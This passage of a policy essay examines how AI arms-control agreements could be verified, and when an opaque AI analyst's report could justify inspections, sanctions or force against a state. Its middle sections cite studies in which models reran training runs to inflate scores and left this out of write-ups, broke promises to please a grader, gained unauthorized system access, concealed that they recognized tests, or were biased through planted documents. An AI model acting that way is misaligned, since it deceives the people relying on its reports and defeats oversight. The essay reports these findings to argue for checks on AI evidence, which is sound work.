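| Baker and colleagues | Part of one of six layers; satellite images are only a supplement | Security features in chips, devices attached to them, interviews and whistleblowers |
| Scher and Thiergart | Help find undeclared sites | Tracking chips from the factory and inspecting data centers |
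| Harack and colleagues | Show the broad shape of a state's computing and power investments | Equipment in data centers, installed with the state's cooperation |
| Scher and colleagues | A key source of information, with separate American and Chinese efforts | Gathering chips into monitored sites with inspectors present |

Baker and colleagues intend each layer, if fully built, to be able to verify compliance on its own. National intelligence work counts as a layer because it can include spies and hacking as well as intercepted communications. They class satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements because a competent cheater could evade them. Evading them can still force a cheater to take other risks. For example, a government that put its chips underwater to hide them from satellites would have to hire a specialist company, whose staff could reveal the project.

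Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that searching for secret data centers is "unlikely to be the load-bearing part" of an agreement, though it might work if only sites above 50,000 chips mattered. Their main reason was that chips are easy to hide among other computers, and better analysis doesn't change that, even though AI has improved enormously since then. They also argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready. For example, they thought chips that can securely report their own location were at least two years away.

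Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centers matter as well as large ones. If that assumption is wrong, remote analysis could replace more inspections than they expect, but verifiers would still need equipment inside the declared sites. They judge that states couldn't verify rules on data center computations today but could within about five years of serious effort.

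Until the equipment is ready, Scher and colleagues would rely on human inspectors with continuous access to the declared chips. They point to the IAEA, which supplements its inspectors with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

Analysis and inspection aren't fully interchangeable. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will choose whichever route is least likely to expose it, so an agreement is only about as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors catch 99 percent of violations at declared sites but searchers find only 72 percent of hidden ones, a cheating government will build a hidden site. If AI analysis then raises the detection rate for hidden sites to 99.9 percent, the same government will do better to cheat at a declared site, where satellite images are little help.

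### The right to demand a visit

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Any member can request an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

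The accused state still has some protection. It can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. It can also remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. These rules suit a search for chemicals, but at an AI site, logging off the computers could hide the evidence the inspectors came to find.

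No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, even though the United States accused both Russia and Iran of violations during that time. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing embarrasses itself and may reveal what its spies know. It may also face a demand to inspect its own military sites. A better AI analyst could make the embarrassment less likely, but it wouldn't remove the other risks.

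In the nuclear system, inspectors rather than rival governments decide when to request an inspection. Under the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, inspectors can request "complementary access" to check for undeclared nuclear material or work. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the same site. The IAEA makes dozens of these visits in a typical year. Governments probably find them easier to accept than challenge inspections because many are routine and don't imply an accusation.

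Refusals are rare, but they tend to occur in the cases that matter most. In January 2020, the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared locations in Iran. Iran refused for about seven months, and when inspectors took samples, they found uranium particles. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. Such a delay would help a covert AI project much more than a nuclear one, because chips leave no residue. In seven months, 10,000 H100s could also perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than the strictest proposed caps allow.

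The IAEA also has an older power to demand a special inspection, which it has rarely used. In February 1993 it demanded access to two sites in North Korea, after the United States had provided satellite images and other intelligence. The images showed the IAEA where to look, but North Korea refused to let inspectors in and announced the next month that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

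A refusal to cooperate is itself evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat it as a violation, so that accusers wouldn't have to prove what was inside a suspected site. States also wouldn't have to reveal their best intelligence. But this would pressure an innocent government to open a military site that it had good reasons to keep secret.

Scher and colleagues' draft deals with delay better than either existing system. Once the agreement's Executive Council approves a challenge inspection, the accused state has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials can watch the site and search any people and vehicles that leave. Delay matters because a covert project could pack up quickly. A site with 10,000 H100s has 1,250 servers of eight chips each. If 25 teams each removed one server every half hour, they could empty the site in 25 hours. With a week's warning,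 four teams would be enough.

However, the draft has a serious flaw in that either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. They would be the council's first members, the council must approve each inspection by consensus, and Article X makes no exception for a member under suspicion. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. Since the agreement is mainly meant to reassure these two governments about each other, it would be better to let either one order an inspection of the other. The limit of 20 visits a year would still prevent constant harassment.

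### Could strong analysis make access unnecessary?

Some arms control agreements have worked without inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with their 1972 agreement on strategic missiles using only satellites and other national technical means. This worked because the agreement limited missile launchers, such as silos and submarine tubes, which were large enough to count from satellites. It didn't limit how many warheads each missile carried, which satellites couldn't show.

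An AI agreement could follow this example by limiting something visible, such as the number of data centers above 100 megawatts. Governments could then monitor each other without sending anyone inside, and a strong AI analyst might make that monitoring reliable enough for them to sign. But the agreement would not cover smaller sites or what the permitted data centers were training.

Avoiding inspections would also remove a major obstacle to a deal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that states may see verification as a threat to their security or an intrusion into domestic affairs. Even the location and size of a computing site can be strategically sensitive. Scher and colleagues would therefore give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks there. A government that would refuse 303 visits might accept 7, especially if it could see that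 the buildings weren't chosen as an excuse for spying.

The case for giving inspectors access is that it can also make agreements possible. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control near the end of the Cold War and eventually helped produce the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, that treaty let inspectors monitor the gates of designated former missile production sites. They could weigh vehicles and in some cases x-ray them, but couldn't enter the sites. Inspectors at the edge of a data center could similarly measure its power, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues think that these measurements would give some clues, but that real assurance would probably also require cameras, devices on the chips or people inside.

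Convincing other countries is also hard without access. Baker and colleagues suggest that a smaller country might still trust the United States to watch China, and China to watch the United States, because each has a strong interest in catching the other. That would help with the worry that a violation might go unnoticed, but not much with the worry that one of them might exaggerate.

Inspections can also help a government that is wrongly accused. In the example with 30,000 buildings, about 5 of the 7 on the final list contain no covert AI project. A government can show its own photographs and records of those buildings, but its rivals may assume the evidence is fake. Letting inspectors in might be the only convincing way to clear its name.

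Remote analysis could replace most inspections under an agreement that limited only very large, visible sites. It could replace far fewer if the limit were low or depended on what declared chips were doing. The strictest proposals have both features, and under them better AI analysis would mainly help inspectors choose which undeclared buildings to visit.

AI might also make inspections less intrusive. Baker and colleagues describe AI auditors that could examine a company's code and models inside a secure computer cluster, run new tests as they went, and report little more than a verdict. An AI auditor's memory could be erased before it left, unlike a human inspector's. When they wrote in 2025, it was unclear when AI would be capable and reliable enough to do this, and today's systems are much closer. But each government would still need to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the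 auditor, which might be harder than agreeing on a team of human inspectors.

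## Whether an opaque AI's conclusion can justify action against a state

Suppose an AI analyst reports that a building is a covert AI site, the other parties ask to inspect it, and the accused government refuses. Someone could then argue for sanctions, or even an attack, on the strength of the report:

1. The AI analyst is reliable on questions of this kind.
2. It reports with high confidence that the building is a covert site.
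3. Waiting for more evidence would be dangerous.
4. So the other parties are justified in acting against the state.

An AI analyst's report of a covert training project would be hard to dismiss if the analyst had a much better record than any human expert. But the analyst would probably be opaque, meaning that people couldn't trace how its billions of parameters produced the conclusion. They would have to judge the report by the analyst's past results and any evidence it could cite.

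### A record on easier questions

An AI analyst could build a long track record on ordinary questions, such as whether a new building in Ohio is a warehouse or a data center. But models are not yet reliable even at ordinary work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, and the best two scored 65 percent on average. The sanctioned project might have a much better system, but covert sites are rare and carefully disguised, so a good record on ordinary buildings might not carry over to them.

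An AI analyst can do well in a test and still be wrong about most of the sites it flags in a real country, simply because covert sites are rare. Suppose it flags 900 of 1,000 mock covert sites and 10 of 1,000 ordinary buildings in a test, so 99 percent of its flags are right. With the same error rates, less than 1 percent of its flags would be right in the earlier example of a country with 3 covert sites among 30,000 buildings.

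What a government needs to know is whether the analyst is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of all the claims to which it gives a probability of 90 percent, about 90 percent should turn out to be true:

P(claim is true | analyst states probability p) = p

Calibration isn't enough by itself. An analyst that gave every building in that country a probability of 1 in 10,000 would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates would be useless because they wouldn't distinguish one building from another.

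The accuracy of the AI's stated confidence is also very hard to measure, because so few reports get a definite answer. To be 95 percent confident that claims marked "99 percent" are right at least 99 percent of the time, inspectors would have to check about 300 of them and find no mistakes. At 20 inspections a year, that would take 15 years, and developers would have replaced the model many times by then.

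The answers that do arrive are also biased. Inspectors rarely visit buildings that the analyst cleared, so nobody learns about most of its misses. If inspectors visit a flagged building and find an empty hall, either the analyst was wrong or the owner moved the chips before they arrived. If the agency always assumes the owner moved the chips, it will never record a false alarm.

Mock sites avoid this problem because the testers know the answers, but they cover only the tricks that the testers thought of.

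### Models that overstate their results

Recent experiments give a more direct reason for caution. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, and neither came close. Both then repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. The transcripts show that both models recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left them out.

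Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a reader could have discovered the problem only by checking the work behind them. An AI analyst could mislead a government in the same way. If a single analysis of an innocent building has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, 20 independent analyses have a 64 percent chance of raising at least one. A report that included only the false alarms would look convincing.

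Training can also push a model toward whatever is favored by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model. They made two copies of each and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

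| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. These versions had no safety training, so a released model might do better. But safety training is difficult for an AI analyst, because the people grading its reports usually won't know the true answer. If they reward reports that sound convincing or match what officials expect, the model may learn to write such reports. An agency that had recently missed a covert site might reward the model for raising alarms.

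Developers see related problems outside such experiments. Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, and the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems behind the incidents. Such reasoning would be a serious fault in an analyst that must weigh innocent explanations fairly.

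### Looking inside the model

One way to catch such faults is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this may be getting less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

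Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and another copy to reconstruct the activity from those words. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested but didn't say so. It would be important to know whether an AI analyst did the same, because one that recognized mock sites might treat them more carefully than real ones.

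But the training only rewards accurate reconstruction, so nothing in it directly requires the descriptions to be true. Lindsey says that Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main defense. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. A government could reasonably use these tools to find reasons to distrust a report, but treating a clean result as proof that the report was sound would be much riskier.

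### What "high confidence" should mean

Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in its current form in 2015, sets rules for how US intelligence agencies report conclusions. It assigns probability ranges to terms such as "likely" (55 to 80 percent), "very likely" (80 to 95 percent) and the highest term on the scale, "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent).

The directive distinguishes confidence from likelihood. Likelihood is the probability that a claim is true, while confidence reflects the quality of the sources and reasoning behind the estimate. An analyst might have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but judge a covert site 80 percent likely with low confidence because the judgment depends on a single informant. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An AI analyst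 that reports only "high confidence" therefore omits the probability that a government needs.

The directive's other standards would also be useful for an AI analyst.

| What the directive requires | What it would mean for a suspected AI site |
| --- | --- |
| Describe the quality of the sources | Say which records the accused state or a rival could have forged |
| Explain the uncertainty | Give the probability under several assumptions about how common covert sites are |
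| Separate information from assumptions | Keep "the lease names this company" apart from "the company is probably a front" |
| Analyze alternatives | Give the best innocent explanation and the evidence that would support it |
| Explain changes in judgment | Say why the analyst cleared the building last year and flags it now |

A language model could easily write a report that appeared to meet all these standards, but the reasons it gave might have little to do with how it reached the conclusion. Investigators can test this by removing a piece of evidence and running the analysis again. If the report calls an invoice decisive, but the probability stays at 97 percent without it, the explanation was wrong.

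### How dangerous it is to wait

The case for acting quickly depends on what action would achieve. Let B be the benefit of acting if the site is covert, C the harm of acting if it is innocent, and p the probability that it is covert. Acting is better than doing nothing if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a mistaken attack would do nine times as much harm as a justified one would do good, the probability that the AI's conclusion is correct has to be above 90 percent.

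However, a government that does not act today can usually still act next week, so B should include only the harm that acting today would prevent and acting next week would not. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a week is a quarter of the time needed for a 10^25 FLOP training run but less than 3 percent of the time needed for a 10^26 FLOP run. If the site is still under construction, waiting a week may do almost no harm.

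Waiting is most dangerous just before a training run finishes, because an attack can't remove a model that someone has already copied elsewhere. But outsiders can't see how far a run has got. If the AI analyst reports that the site will finish on Friday, someone has to check that conclusion too, and it is probably harder to check than the site's location.

How long a government can wait for an inspection also depends on the type of agreement. Under Plan A, a small covert project would probably be slow enough to leave plenty of time for one. If everyone else has stopped and the covert project is close to a dangerous model, a delay of a few weeks could be too long. In either case, the government should weigh the danger of waiting against the danger of attacking a nuclear-armed state.

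### Being right and being able to show it

A government may not be justified in acting on the AI analyst's report about the building, even if the report is correct. An agency that picked the building by tossing a coin could also be right, but it would have no reason to think so. An agency whose AI analyst had a good record on similar cases would have a reason, even if nobody could follow the analysis. To show others that reason, it would need evidence they could examine themselves.

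If an AI analyst has a good record, its report could justify an inspection even if it can't explain its conclusion, but the report wouldn't justify punishment if the inspection never happens. American courts treat police dogs similarly. They let police search a car after a trained dog signals that it smells drugs, because the dog's record justifies the search even though the dog can't explain itself. But to convict the driver of having drugs, prosecutors normally have to produce the drugs.

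A government's ability to show its reasons matters even when its accusation is true. Other countries can't tell whether a government that cites a secret AI system has an accurate analysis or is lying. If they accepted one government's unexplained verdict as grounds for an attack, any state with a capable AI system could claim the same right. The accused state also needs to know the evidence to correct a mistake, for example by showing that a suspicious cooling plant belongs to a hospital.

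### Evidence before the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states, has decided several times what counts as proof against a government. The court would be too slow to stop a training run, but its judgments are a guide to what neutral judges accept as proof.

The closest precedent is the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 45 sailors and officers died (ICJ, summary of the judgment, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*). Britain argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help. Its main witness said he had seen mines being loaded onto the ships. The ICJ (1949) sent two experts to the Yugoslav port to check, and decided that the evidence was insufficient because such a grave charge required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached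 here."

Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The judges held that a state doesn't necessarily know everything that happens on its territory. But a state's control of its territory often prevents its accuser from collecting direct evidence there, so the judges allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence," provided that the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt."

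Two sets of facts persuaded the Court. First, Albania had kept a close watch on the channel and had even fired toward British ships. After Britain found the minefield, Albania protested against the minesweeping but not the mines, and didn't investigate who had laid them. Second, the Court's experts calculated that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, with one mine only 500 meters from the shore, so Albanian lookouts should have seen it happen. By 11 votes to 5, the Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships. In *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*, the Soviet judge doubted that indirect evidence of this kind could ever establish a state's responsibility.

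An AI analyst's evidence would also often be indirect, and the majority's approach allows such evidence. Missing chips, a hidden power cable and a guarded building might together support only one reasonable conclusion. But the judges in the Corfu Channel case could follow every step from the facts to the verdict. They could not do so if the only link between the facts and the accusation were an opaque model's output of 97 percent.

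The Court also ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty in gathering its evidence. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines before anyone could remove them. The Court still relied on the mines that the navy found. A government that raided a suspected data center to seize its chips would likewise have difficulty defending the raid, whatever it found there.

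The United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. When it later had to justify the attacks in court, it presented satellite images of Iranian missile sites. The ICJ (2003) found that the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for the missile attack, and that the evidence about the mine was inconclusive. Other mines in the area had serial numbers matching Iranian ones, but this didn't prove who had laid the mine that hit the ship. Similarly, a serial number might show who bought a missing AI chip but not who uses it now.

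The International Court of Justice hasn't set out a single scale of proof. In a thesis on the Court's practice, Bills finds that it asks for "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" evidence of grave charges but often accepts "sufficient" evidence in other cases. The standard has varied in cases on force, and *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* concludes that the standard for self-defense is still unclear.

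The International Court of Justice (ICJ) requires fully conclusive evidence of genocide, and infers genocidal intent only if no other inference is reasonable. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argues that this makes findings of genocide rare by design. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the Court held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish genocide, but not for committing it.

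Albania and Serbia were both held responsible for a failure that was easier to prove than the main accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agreements treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, which would work the same way because anyone at the gate could confirm that the guards had turned inspectors away. The accused state wouldn't have to prove its innocence. But as Just Security argues about Myanmar's defense against a genocide claim, a state that offers no explanation runs a greater risk that the judges will accept its accuser's.

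### Ways to check an AI's conclusion

Supporters of acting on an AI's report can reply that human analysts are opaque too. An experienced image analyst may recognize a missile site at a glance but struggle to say how. Many of the people behind the American judgment on Iraq's weapons in 2003 explained their reasoning badly. The opacity of human judgment is a good reason not to hold AI to an impossible standard, but it doesn't justify attacking a country on an unexplained judgment, whether it comes from a person or an AI.

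AI is easier to test than people in some respects. Investigators can give a model the same case a thousand times and change one fact each time, whereas a person would remember their earlier answers. But 50 copies of one model will probably share the same blind spots, while 50 human analysts at an agency have different backgrounds and may disagree.

A stronger reply is that the AI analyst can lead people to evidence they can check. It might search ten million records and return an invoice, a lease and two satellite images. An investigator could then call the supplier, confirm the lease and examine the images. If the case holds up, nobody has to trust the AI. Similarly, anyone can check that two numbers multiply to give a third, even if finding them took a supercomputer.

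This method works best when the conclusion depends mostly on a few documents. If it depends on thousands of faint correlations, people can't check them all, and the report should count only as a lead. An AI with ten million records could also probably select enough of them to make almost any large building look suspicious. To guard against this, investigators could give a second AI the same records and ask it to make the best case for innocence. They could also ask for equally thorough files on 20 ordinary buildings, to see how unusual the suspected building is.

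Other countries could run their own AI systems on the same data. If an American system and a Chinese one agreed about a site in China, that would be strong evidence, since the two governments have opposite interests. Agreement between two American systems would be weaker evidence because they would be more likely to share errors. If two systems each wrongly flag 1 percent of innocent buildings and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.01 percent of those buildings. If half of each system's errors are shared, both will flag about 0.5 percent, 50 times as many.

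Governments could also lie about what their systems found. To prevent this, they could agree on the questions in advance and run all the systems on computers that each side had inspected. They would still have to share the data, which might reveal how sharp their satellite images are or whose phones they have tapped.

Secret evidence could go to a small panel from neutral countries. The panel would examine the intercepts, question the officials who handled them and publish only its conclusion. The United States set a partial precedent when it gave the IAEA satellite images of North Korea. The panel could also ask those officials whether several reports came from one informant, which outsiders can't do.

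But the accused state would have trouble answering evidence it couldn't see, and any member of the panel could leak that evidence. The state might also reject the panel's members, so the parties to an agreement would have to choose them before a dispute began. The panel could let the accused state answer a summary, for example by asking about a delivery of servers to a named town in March without revealing who reported it. Even then, the panel's approval would be more convincing if it could also publish some evidence.

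### An owner who steers the findings

The sanctioned project's owner could bias the AI analyst through its training, its instructions or the data it receives. The simplest way to bias the published findings is to run an unbiased analyst on every country and publish only what it finds about rivals, which requires no technical skill.

More subtle steering would be hard to detect. Højmark and colleagues changed models' behavior by training them on false documents, without putting the false claims in the task instructions. An owner could use the same technique to teach an AI analyst that a certain country always cheats. An inspector who read the analyst's instructions would find nothing wrong.

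One test for bias is to swap the names of two countries in a file and see whether the conclusion changes. A change wouldn't always mean bias, because one country may be more likely to cheat and so have a higher base rate. The analyst should therefore report the likelihood ratio separately from the base rate. If the same photograph of a building becomes stronger evidence when it is labeled "China," the analyst needs a good explanation, such as a difference in how the two countries build data centers.

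A neutral body could also hide mock sites in the owner's country and see whether the analyst reports them. The body could keep a sealed log of every search, including those that found nothing, to prevent selective publication. It would need to confirm that the model it tested is the one in use, which it could do by comparing the cryptographic hashes of the two model files. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

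The owner might refuse all this to protect its most valuable model. It could then search with the secret model and give the results to a weaker model that several governments had tested. The weaker model might never have found the invoice and the lease, but it could check whether they supported the accusation. This arrangement wouldn't reveal violations that the owner chose to ignore, so other countries would still need to run their own searches.

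### Matching the response to the evidence

A government has options between ignoring a report and starting a war. The earlier formula gives each response its own minimum probability, depending on how harmful a mistake would be. The ratios in this table are invented, but their order should be fairly uncontroversial.

| Response | Harm of a mistake compared with benefit if right | Minimum probability | What others should be able to check |
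| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private questions | 1 to 99 | 1% | Nothing yet |
| Challenge inspection | 1 to 9 | 10% | A summary of the reasons |
| Broad sanctions | 3 to 1 | 75% | Images and records, examined by several governments |
| Force | 49 to 1 | 98% | All of that, plus a neutral panel's review of secret evidence |

An opaque AI's report can be enough to justify questioning a state. The Corfu Channel judgment supports this: a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory and can't simply reply that it knows nothing. The report might also be enough to justify an inspection if the analyst has done well in tests on mock sites.

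Suppose the AI analyst's conclusion and company records together imply a 31 percent probability that a building houses covert AI training. That justifies an inspection but not sanctions. Now suppose the government refuses the inspection. If a guilty government would refuse 80 percent of the time and an innocent one, perhaps protecting military secrets, would refuse 20 percent of the time, the refusal has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability to 64 percent. The other parties could then offer something less intrusive, such as a power meter at the gate. If the government refused that too, and a guilty government was three times as likely to do so as an innocent one, the probability would reach 84 percent.

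At that point, sanctions would be reasonable if the evidence behind the AI's conclusion had survived outside checks. The accusers could start with measures that are easy to reverse, such as stopping sales of chips and cooling equipment, and lift them as soon as inspectors got in. An innocent government could then end the sanctions quickly by admitting inspectors, so a mistaken accusation would do less harm.

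An attack can't be undone, so it requires more certainty than other responses. Inspectors would need to confirm about 150 of an AI analyst's reports in a row to show, from inspections alone, that its claims are right at least 98 percent of the time. At 20 inspections a year, that would take more than seven years. For the foreseeable future, most of the certainty would therefore have to come from evidence that people could examine without relying on the AI.

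Certainty about the facts wouldn't make an attack lawful either. The ICJ's overview of *Oil Platforms (Islamic Republic of Iran v. United States of America)* explains that the United States could claim self-defense only if Iran had attacked it and the US response was necessary and proportional. Training an AI model in secret isn't an armed attack in the ordinary sense. The UN Security Council can authorize force in other situations, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution against themselves.
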